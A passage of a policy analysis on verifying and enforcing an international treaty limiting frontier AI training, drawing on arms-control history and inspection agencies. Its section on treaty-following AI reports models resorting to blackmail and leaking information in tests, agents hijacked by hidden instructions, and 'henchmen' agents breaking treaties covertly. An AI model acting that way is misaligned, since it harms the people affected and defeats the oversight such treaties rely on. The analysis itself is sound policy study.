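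If effort fell to 10% of its previous level and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold margin would last ten times as long. If progress had previously been threefold a year, the margin would last 42 years instead of 4.2. If it had been sixtyfold a year, the margin would last 11 years. Nobody knows whether progress would slow that much, because the people who continued might be unusually able or have a government's full support.

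AI systems could take over much of AI research. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few people, so interviews and whistleblowers would reveal less. Inspectors could monitor what models do on declared chips, which Scher thinks would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. But running a model takes relatively few chips, and inspectors would need to cover nearly every cluster that could run one. A research ban is therefore easier to verify if it begins before AI systems can do the research.

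Inspectors would also need a clear definition of banned research, which Scher does not provide. Without one, two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a cheaper way to train a medical model was allowed, even if they had seen every line of code.

### What earlier inspections suggest

In April 2026 Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held a two-day research sprint on possible lessons from arms control for AI governance. Participants used a database of 99 verification mechanisms from treaties dated 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties in it, while the two other teams discussed here count 31.

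In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues find that the parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms in two-party treaties. In treaties with more members, international bodies carry out 47% of the mechanisms. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore probably begin with each country's inspectors in the other's data centres.

All ten promises in the database not to interfere with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, also come from two-party treaties. Either clause would be useful in an AI treaty, since satellites are one of the few tools already available for finding large hidden sites. Neither clause would require new technology or letting anyone into a laboratory.

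International bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI, with continuous monitoring of data such as electricity use and chip exports, and visits to investigate anything unusual. They would also let unusual data trigger an inspection automatically, because states are reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

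*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification rules of 31 treaties from 0 to 100. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 59. The INF Treaty scored 54, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification system, scored 19. The exact scores depend on weights the researchers chose. The paper attributes the strongest systems more to political symmetry than to the danger of the weapons, since both sides had equal reason and ability to demand close inspection.

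These data show which checks governments accepted, but not how many violations those checks caught. They are more useful for predicting what states might agree to than what would work for AI, because permitted and forbidden uses are harder to tell apart for AI chips than for uranium or nerve agents.

### What is ready and what would settle the dispute

Ansari sorts 20 hardware methods by readiness, from those that governments could use now to those that exist only as ideas. Several of the methods that a treaty most needs, including meters on chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, still require basic development. Ansari argues that such hardware needn't be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. Adding the other studies gives roughly this picture:

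| Task | Works now | Needs engineering | No known solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Inspecting sites, counting chips, confirming that machines are off | Recomputing training runs, power sensors, network fingerprints, meters on chips | Proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability |
| Undeclared data centres | Satellites for sites above about 10 MW, trade records, intelligence, whistleblowers | A complete chip registry, checks on chip location | Reliably finding sites of 1,000 chips or fewer |
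| Banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident auditors | Automatic review of code and of how people use models | Finding all small experiments on hidden chips |

On this evidence, governments could soon verify a ban on very large training runs with fair confidence, provided they were willing to shut down chips whose use they couldn't check. They could not verify a limit as low as MIRI's against a determined state, because sites too small for satellites could break it within months. The main disputes are about how soon the engineering will be ready and how much the small sites matter. Five demonstrations would help to settle them:

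1. **A blind trial in a working data centre.** The operator would mix unannounced training runs with ordinary work, and a foreign team would try to identify them from sensors and network fingerprints. If the team caught nearly all the long runs with few false alarms, states could allow permitted work to continue. If it succeeded only with the operator's help, they would have to rely more on shutdowns.
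2. **A search for hidden sites.** One government would select sites of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips on its own territory, and an ally would look for them with satellites, power records and intelligence. The results would show whether the breaking point is really near 10,000 chips.
3. **A full count of existing chips.** Governments would compare manufacturers' sales with what owners can show to inspectors. If the number of unexplained chips fell from about a million to below 100,000, a hidden site of that size would become very unlikely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that enforcing American export controls is a good opportunity to test such checks.
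4. **A comparison of research reviews.** American and Chinese reviewers would separately classify the same hundred projects as allowed or banned. If they often disagreed, better access to laboratories would not make the ban enforceable.
5. **A yearly measurement of training efficiency.** Researchers would reproduce an older model's abilities with the latest methods and publish how much compute they needed. Negotiators could then estimate how long a threshold would last and how often they would have to lower it.

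Governments could begin all five without a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend voluntary pilots at AI companies, cooperation with national AI security institutes, and contests in which experts try to defeat the proposed devices. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could help run the data-centre trial, since they would already be inside two companies whose work a treaty would cover.

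## Whether states would keep the treaty

Good inspections raise the chance of catching a violator, but a government may still decide that cheating on a treaty, or leaving it, is worth the consequences. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about how often governments reason this way. The answer affects what a treaty on frontier AI should contain, because states that break rules by mistake mostly need clearer rules and technical help, while those that break them on purpose need to expect that cheating will leave them worse off.

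### Why states usually comply

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states tend to keep their treaties. Governments join treaties voluntarily, usually after spending years shaping the terms to suit their interests. Officials then follow the rules largely by routine, because reassessing whether compliance is worthwhile each time would take too much effort. Chayes and Chayes don't claim to have measured this tendency, and they doubt that anyone could. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

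"On Compliance", a 1993 paper by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, traces most lapses to unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time it takes to change an economy. The Reagan administration stretched unclear wording to test missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned testing the components of a space-based defence, but a legal unit in the US Defense Department approved each American test under its own secret rules, usually because the device was too weak to work as a component. Outsiders couldn't always observe the features that made a test legal, and the US would probably have rejected the same argument from the Soviet Union. An AI treaty would invite similar disputes if it judged a training run by its purpose, which only the developer knows for certain.

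A state may also break a treaty innocently, because it lacks the capacity to comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half of its members had fully reported how much of these chemicals they consumed. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures.

Chayes and Chayes also argue that treaties can survive some violations, just as American highways work even though average speeds exceed the limit. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, but in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States complained for years and made progress on new agreements conditional on resolving the issue. The Soviet Union eventually admitted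 the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout.

Governments could not safely be so patient with a forbidden AI model. A radar takes years to build and its owner can tear it down, but nobody may ever know where all the copies of a model are. Chayes and Chayes's argument applies better to late registrations, missing reports and disputes over whether two linked training runs count as one.

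A treaty can fail even when every member complies. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the International Whaling Convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold could fail in the same way.

### Easy treaties and hard ones

High compliance may only show that governments choose easy treaties. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with an imaginary school board member who counts wrong notes at school orchestra concerts. She finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

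A treaty can be called deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The first American-Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, was shallow by this measure. It froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly the existing level, let both sides add missiles on submarines, and did little to stop them from improving their weapons.

Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to show why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Either can gain for a while by breaking the agreement, and the other then punishes it by refusing to cooperate. A 5% cut needs a punishment of two periods. Even a permanent end to cooperation can sustain a cut of at most about 37%. Beyond that, the immediate gain from cheating exceeds everything the cheater would lose later. These figures depend on the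 model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5%, but they illustrate how the temptation to cheat can grow faster than the benefits of a treaty.

Trade agreements have followed this pattern. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in 1994, they also gave the new World Trade Organization (WTO) stronger enforcement powers. A country that wins a case can retaliate unless every member objects, whereas under the old rules the losing side could block the ruling. However, the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeal body, which became unable to hear cases in December 2019. A powerful state that dislikes a penalty can sometimes disable the institution that authorises it.

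An agreement between the United States and China to compare AI testing methods would be shallow, because their companies already test models. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be extremely deep. If both governments kept the testing agreement for ten years, that would be little evidence of whether they would keep the ban.

The best statistical evidence supports Downs and colleagues in part. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security mostly did not. For the latter group, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. The review also gives some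 support to Chayes and Chayes, since the treaties that did work seemed to do so through social pressure and changing norms.

Researchers can't assign treaties to countries at random, and governments that accept strong enforcement may already mean to comply. The average also covers very different promises. If a government breaks a human rights treaty, other governments lose little and often do nothing. A rival that broke a limit on frontier AI would threaten the other parties directly, so they would watch it more closely and have more reason to respond.

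### Why honest states refuse inspections

A state that intends to comply may still refuse the checks that would prove it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating, but the same information can help a rival attack or win an arms race. The more tempting it is to cheat, the closer the monitoring has to be. If the closest monitoring a state can safely accept is still too loose to reassure its rival, the two can't reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

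Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to question the security service that hid Iraq's weapons work, but it also guarded Saddam. Washington took his resistance to inspections as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

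The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles went better because the two sides found a less revealing form of inspection. In the early 1980s the United States demanded access to almost any missile site at any time, but later realised that it could not accept such visits to its own factories. Under the final INF Treaty, inspectors could use a sensor at the factory gate to check whether a missile was a banned type without seeing the details of permitted ones.

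Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying, two states could always reach a deal, however much either might gain by cheating. A cheater would do no better than without a treaty, because its rival would notice immediately and respond as it would have without one. While both complied, they would save the cost of an arms race. Inspection methods that protect secrets, such as network fingerprints, are therefore politically important as well as convenient. But Coe and Vaynman also assume that the treaty doesn't slow the rival's response and that the two states can share the savings in a way that satisfies both. A government that expected to win the AI race permanently might ask for more than its rival could offer.

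*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. While checking these declarations, inspectors might learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which data centres do national-security work. A rival could also store the data and study them years later with better AI. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier. Daley would let the inspected state audit what inspectors collect, keep and pass on, but calls it conjecture whether this would work against a hostile government.

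When states can't agree on inspections, they may limit only what they can check from outside. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. An AI treaty might similarly cover only training runs that need data centres large enough for satellites to find.

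### A simple model of cheating

A simple model relates the temptation to cheat, the quality of inspections and the size of penalties. Suppose complying with the treaty is worth 0 to a government. If it cheats and nobody discovers this in time, it gains *g*. If others discover it in time, it gains nothing and loses *s*, for example through sanctions or lost trade. Let *p* be the probability of discovery in time. Cheating is then worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *ps* on average. The government complies if this is negative, which happens when *p* > *g*/(*g* + *s*).

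| Gain from cheating (*g*) | *p* needed if the cost is 50 | *p* needed if the cost is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

Weak inspections are enough to deter a minor violation, but deterring a violation with a gain of 1,000 requires near-certain detection unless the penalty is also very large. If inspectors had a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre and the penalty was 50, they would deter gains of up to about 21. The same formula, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 10, gives the earlier estimate that sabotage would have to succeed more than ten times in eleven.

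The "in time" condition is hard to meet. Inspectors have to notice a forbidden training run and convince other governments that it is a violation, and those governments have to act before the developer finishes and copies the model. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 80% and 70%, *p* is only about 0.5. Daley similarly describes late detection as information rather than a warning. At a site with 100,000 H100 chips, a run at MIRI's limit would be over within hours, so even inspectors inside the building might be too late. A limit of 10²⁷ operations would leave months to investigate and negotiate.

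If leaders believe that AI will decide which country dominates the century, the gain from cheating, *g*, becomes enormous. Ordinary sanctions then have little effect, and penalties large enough to matter could mean war. Better detection helps, but governments can also reduce *g*, because a secret lead is worth less if rivals can catch up quickly. Leaving existing chips in place, as MIRI's draft treaty does, lets a violator train a forbidden model sooner, but it also lets everyone else resume sooner. If a lead had to last two years to become permanent and rivals could catch up in two months, a violator would gain little.

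The model leaves out several things that could change its result:

- **Fear of the other side.** A government may cheat because it suspects that its rival already is. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a cheating rival, and thinks that it can avoid this loss only by cheating successfully itself. This adds 100 to a gain of 10, and raises the *p* needed at a cost of 50 from 0.17 to 0.69.
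- **False accusations.** If inspectors wrongly accuse honest states 10% of the time, complying has a cost as well. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, the *p* needed rises from 0.17 to 0.25.
- **Unwilling enforcers.** A penalty deters only if somebody imposes it. Other governments may need the violator's trade or fear its army.
- **Divided governments.** A state is not one person. Its scientists may hide work from its leaders, and its companies may break a limit that its leaders want to keep.
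- **The danger of AI itself.** Winning may be worth less than leaders expect. If success is worth 1,000, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs 10,000, a secret project has an average value of −100, even if nobody ever discovers it.

Supporters of a halt can take some hope from the last point. A leader who believed that superintelligence would probably escape control would need little deterrence. But leaders may trust their own scientists to control a system they would never trust a rival to build, in which case the model's original problem returns.

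### What happened to earlier treaties

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can break a treaty it helped to negotiate when the chance of discovery is low. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its weapons work, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the true scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

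Tens of thousands of people had worked on the programme. If each had had an independent 1% chance a year of reporting it, as in the earlier example of a secret data centre, it would almost certainly have been exposed within a month. But most knew little outside their own work and had good reason to fear the security services. Whistleblowers are therefore a weaker safeguard in a closed state than that calculation suggests. Some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the United States was running a similar programme, although it had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and there were no inspections that could have corrected them.

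In North Korea, detection worked but the response was too weak. Chayes and Chayes list the country among the successes of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because it had accepted inspections in 1992 under outside pressure. Inspectors soon found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993, the same spring that their article appeared, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended this decision a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and in 1994 it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

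That bargain broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, partly because China did not want to risk the collapse of its neighbour. Other governments had more than three years between the withdrawal and the test, but they might have only weeks after a withdrawal from an AI treaty.

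Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed them by June 2014. But it had not declared everything. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW, which oversees the Convention, held the Syrian government responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

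The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, four years after the attack. Even so, the Chemical Weapons Convention removed most of a large arsenal in the middle of a civil war. It was much less successful at punishing a government whose protector had a veto on the Security Council. The United States and China both have vetoes, so the Council is unlikely to punish either of them for breaking an AI treaty.

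Treaties between great powers have often ended because one side no longer wanted them. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, in 2020 (HCSS, 2024). New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, failed more gradually. The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

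A dispute over Taiwan could disrupt an AI treaty, as the war in Ukraine disrupted New START, even if both sides had kept every promise about AI. But an analysis of a wider range of cases in War on the Rocks concludes that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues in her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can help adversaries reach a deal.

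The Montreal Protocol has the best record of these treaties. It required members to ban imports of the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and members later banned imports from non-members of products containing them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Members also set up a fund that has paid developing countries more than $4 billion toward the cost of switching to other chemicals. Every UN member state has joined, and the world has phased out nearly all of the chemicals the treaty controls.

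Downs and colleagues consider the original Montreal Protocol shallow, since companies were already prepared to make most of the cuts it required. That fairly describes the 1987 text, which called for a 50% reduction by 2000. But in 1990 members agreed to a complete phase-out, and have since added many other chemicals. An easy treaty can lead to a harder one if companies find affordable substitutes. No such substitute exists for superintelligence, although narrower AI systems could provide some of its benefits.

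The Protocol's members have also handled violations well by combining help with pressure. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop production on schedule. Other members restricted its exports of the chemicals but helped pay to close its factories, which ended production in 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. Independent scientists could find this violation because the chemical spreads through the air, whereas a secret training run leaves much less evidence outside the building.

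### Withdrawal, benefits, penalties and help

These cases suggest that an AI treaty should slow withdrawal and penalize it. NPT members can withdraw on three months' notice if they themselves decide that "extraordinary events" threaten their supreme interests. A complete ban on withdrawal would deter cautious governments from joining, and states would probably break it in a crisis. A better clause would keep inspectors in place during the notice period and require the departing state to return what it gained as a member. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to demand a similar right to recover equipment from states that leave the NPT. Under an AI treaty, the other members could take back or disable chips and cut off remote access to computing.

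Members should receive benefits continuously, so that they always have something to lose. A single large reward years away is easy to doubt or delay, and North Korea never got its two reactors. Access to shared computing or to advanced models could begin on the first day and continue month by month. But this gives the supplier power over the recipient. The treaty would need to specify when a supplier may cut off access, or smaller countries would have reason to fear another sudden shutdown like Anthropic's in June 2026. Benefits alone would do little to restrain a government that expected to gain 1,000, since an additional 50 in lost benefits would lower the *p* needed only from 0.95 to 0.91.

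Penalties should grow with the violation. A late report might lead to questions and an offer of help, and a second one to extra inspections. Daley suggests enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. Downs and colleagues point out that the violator must lose at least as much as it could gain, even if that seems out of proportion to the harm it has done. The first steps should be automatic where possible. More severe steps should require stronger evidence, because inspectors will sometimes be wrong.

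If the United States or China broke the treaty, the main penalty would be the other country resuming its own development. Each country therefore needs to be able to resume quickly, which is one reason for governments to keep research teams and chips available under monitoring. But resuming would end the restraint the treaty was meant to provide, so this penalty suits a major breach better than a small one. For smaller breaches, the two countries could suspend particular benefits while keeping the limits in force.

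Helping states build the capacity to comply is cheap by comparison. The United States and China can afford to track their own data centres, but smaller states may lack officials who can read a chip register or assess a report from a foreign cloud company. The treaty could pay for training and shared software, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does for its members. This would also make deliberate evasion easier to recognise, because a government that had received the help could no longer blame a missing report on a lack of staff.

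### Treaty-following AI

AI agents might themselves make a state's promises more believable. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build agents which obey their users but refuse any order that would break a particular treaty. It would work in four steps:

1. States negotiate a treaty whose text will guide the agents.
2. Each state configures the agents it deploys to treat that text as a limit on what they may do.
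3. An agent compares each order, and its own plan for carrying it out, with the treaty.
4. It does the work if the treaty allows it, and otherwise refuses.

Suppose an official tells an AI agent to divide a forbidden training run among four data centres so that each part stays below the threshold. An ordinary agent might do it, but a treaty-following agent would recognise that the parts formed one run and refuse. The official would then have to find people willing to do the work, or an agent without the restriction.

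The proposal responds to a real danger from AI agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to the law, which *Treaty-Following AI* calls "henchmen". Such agents could break a treaty for their government's benefit without an explicit order, and leaders could deny responsibility. The agents would also have little reason to fear prosecution or leak the plan to a journalist. The article cites experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine, and in which machines carried out dishonest requests much more often than human helpers did. If agents replaced most of the people who would otherwise know about a secret data centre, whistleblowers would be much less likely to expose it. Treaty-following agents would help reverse this, because a government that wanted to cheat would again need many human accomplices.

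The technical difficulties are serious. Developers cannot yet make agents reliably obey any set of rules. In tests that the article describes, leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often after explicit orders not to. An attacker might also hijack an agent with instructions hidden in a web page or document. An official could deceive even a perfectly obedient agent by giving it a false account of the project, or by dividing the work among several agents so that none saw the whole plan.

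The ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe would also affect agents. Two states could give their agents the same text and get different answers about whether fine-tuning counts as a new training run. *Treaty-Following AI* considers using the ordinary international rules of treaty interpretation, or special rules with a court or arbitrator to settle disputes. Lawyers would also have to decide whether a state is responsible for what its agents do. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that it should be, since otherwise a government could blame every violation on its software.

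A foreign government would still need evidence that its rival was using the restricted agents. One demonstration would prove little if officials could switch to another model the next day. Anyone with an open-weight model can also try to train the restriction away. Checking every government computer would be at least as intrusive as inspecting data centres. Armed forces may also refuse to depend on an agent that could misread the treaty during a war, or that an enemy could trick into refusing a lawful order.

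The article suggests that such agents could make some promises nearly irrevocable, such as a leading country's promise to share the benefits of AI with others. But if a state has a legal right to withdraw from the treaty, an agent that follows the text must let the state leave. If the agent keeps refusing to violate the treaty after the state leaves, the state has given up more than it agreed to, and few governments would take that risk with their most capable systems.

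The software that assigns work to chips in declared data centres would be a more practical place to begin. The software would block any job above the treaty's limit and log the attempt. Inspectors would already be on site and could check that the approved version was running. An operator who wanted to cheat would have to replace the software or move the chips, and inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing either.

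## Which existing institutions could do the work

An AI treaty would need institutions to assess the science, set standards, exchange information about incidents, carry out inspections, judge violations, enforce the rules and share the benefits. A body is suited to one of these tasks if it has a legal mandate, qualified staff, access to what it must examine, and the trust of the United States and China. Several bodies come fairly close to meeting these conditions for scientific assessment and standards. Inspection is harder to assign because no existing body has both experienced inspectors and a mandate for AI.

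### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Most of this work rests on comprehensive safeguards agreements, which the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires of every member without nuclear weapons. Such an agreement covers all the nuclear material in a country and works in five steps:

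1. The state sets up an office that keeps accounts of its nuclear material.
2. The office sends the agency the design of each facility and reports on stocks and transfers.
3. Inspectors visit, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind.
4. They compare their findings with the accounts and ask about any difference.
5. The agency reports each year on whether it found signs that the state had diverted material.

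Two numbers largely determine how often inspectors visit. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, allowing for losses along the way. The detection time is how soon the agency aims to notice that this much is missing. It roughly matches the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon:

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
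| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

An AI agency could plan its visits in the same way. Its significant quantity would be the number of chips that could finish a forbidden training run before the next visit. With monthly visits and chips running at 40% of peak speed, that would be about 1,000 H100s for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 for 10²⁵ and a million for 10²⁷. Inspectors would have to monitor a site with 100,000 H100s continuously under the 10²⁴ limit, but quarterly visits might be enough under the 10²⁷ limit.

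Ordinary safeguards concentrate on declared material. A state that accepts the Additional Protocol, the wider agreement that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, also declares its uranium mines, its workshops for centrifuge parts and its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can demand access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site, and can take dust samples. Enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, but an operator can wipe the record of a training run.

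More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Brazil and Egypt are among those that have not. The International Atomic Energy Agency can also request a special inspection of an undeclared site under the older agreements, but it has rarely done so, and North Korea refused one in 1993. Negotiators of an AI treaty would do better to include the power to search for undeclared sites in the original text than to hope that states accept it later.

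When inspectors find a violation, the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. A simple majority can find a state in non-compliance, and no state has a veto. The Board can suspend assistance to that state, and it reports the case to the UN Security Council. The process can be slow. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, the Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

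The IAEA's Board can also rule against a state when great powers object. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China opposed. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack and suspended cooperation with it. Whether or not that accusation is true, a government might have a similar fear about AI inspections, that a rival would use an inspector's report on its data centres to choose targets.

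The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which it spends on verification. An inspectorate for large data centres need not be bigger, because even the highest estimate Koopmanschap and Barten cite for the number of data centres above 10 megawatts is about the number of facilities the IAEA already covers.

Hiring would be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an IAEA or OPCW inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Paying 300 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, which large governments could afford. But the agency would need permission to pay above UN scales, or national AI institutes would have to lend it staff.

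The IAEA's Statute would let the agency do very little of this work itself. It allows safeguards on a state's activities "in the field of atomic energy", so an inspector could visit a reactor that powers a data centre but would have no right to examine the data centre's chips. The agency could still share its experience with cameras, seals and accounting, and train another body's staff.

Anything more would need an amendment, which takes effect only after two-thirds of the agency's roughly 180 members have ratified it. In 1999 members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board, but more than 25 years later too few had ratified it.

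### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The OPCW is closer to what AI needs in one respect, because much of its routine work takes place at private companies. It has around 500 staff, about 100 of them inspectors, and spends roughly €80 million a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals and plants into four groups:

- **Schedule 1:** nerve agents, mustard gas and their closest ingredients. A state may keep no more than a tonne in total, for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment.
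- **Schedule 2:** ingredients with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into inks as well as mustard gas.
- **Schedule 3:** chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that is now an ingredient of plastics.
- **Other plants:** factories that make ordinary organic chemicals but could switch to dangerous ones.

Companies report to their national authority, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. Inspectors then choose which plants to visit, partly at random. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice. Schedule 3 and other plants get 120 hours, and their inspections normally last no more than a day. The OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections a year among some 5,000 plants, or roughly one in twenty. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year in the two lowest-risk groups combined, so countries with large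 chemical industries have the smallest share of their plants inspected.

An AI treaty could use a similar ranking. Inspectors would stay permanently at the largest clusters and visit a random sample of medium ones, while owners of small clusters would only declare them. The OPCW's rules for protecting secrets would suit AI less well. During a challenge inspection, for example, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but inspectors at a data centre would need to check the work on those computers.

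Challenge inspections were meant to catch what routine visits miss. A member sends its request to the Director-General, who must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the team arrives at the border. The Executive Council can stop an abusive request only if 31 of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection and must let the team through the site's perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival at the border.

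No government has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, probably for several reasons. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and may anger a powerful ally of the accused. If the team finds nothing, the accused can claim that inspectors have cleared it, and may request an inspection in return. Governments also have gentler options. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical had been used on British soil, and did not request a challenge inspection in Russia.

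Inspections would also be too slow for AI. The notice period and the wait for access add up to five days, long enough for an operator to finish a run, copy the model and delete the logs. An AI inspectorate would therefore need records that the operator could not alter and inspectors who could act without waiting for an accusation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing chemical weapons by any method, so the OPCW could already investigate a state that used an AI model to design a nerve agent. It could not inspect a data centre merely because someone was training a powerful general model there. Amending the Convention to allow this would be harder than amending the IAEA's Statute, because a single member can block a change to the Convention by voting against it.

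Members can sometimes extend an agency's work without amending its treaty. In June 2018, after Russia's veto had ended the joint investigation in Syria, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons there. They could do this because the Chemical Weapons Convention already covered such attacks. An AI treaty should therefore define its agency's purpose broadly, even if states give the agency only a few powers at first.

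### Scientific assessment

The UN's Scientific Panel has the clearest mandate for assessing AI. It must produce an annual report, can publish briefs on urgent subjects, and may update the General Assembly twice a year. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 places, and no more than two members may share a nationality. Its members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs.

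The UN does not review or approve the AI Panel's findings. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which is slow but makes the conclusions harder for them to disown. The AI Panel can respond faster, as it did with its September brief on loss of control, but governments can more easily ignore findings they dislike. The United States voted against the AI Panel's membership from the start.

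The Panel's main weakness is that it reviews existing research and cannot require a company to hand over logs or an unreleased model. Its mandate also excludes military AI. The UN's digital technology office coordinates its secretariat, with staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The secretariat has enough capacity to write reports but not to test frontier systems.

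The Panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all UN members can compare their policies and discuss them with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce, but governments' interest in AI has grown quickly. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022.

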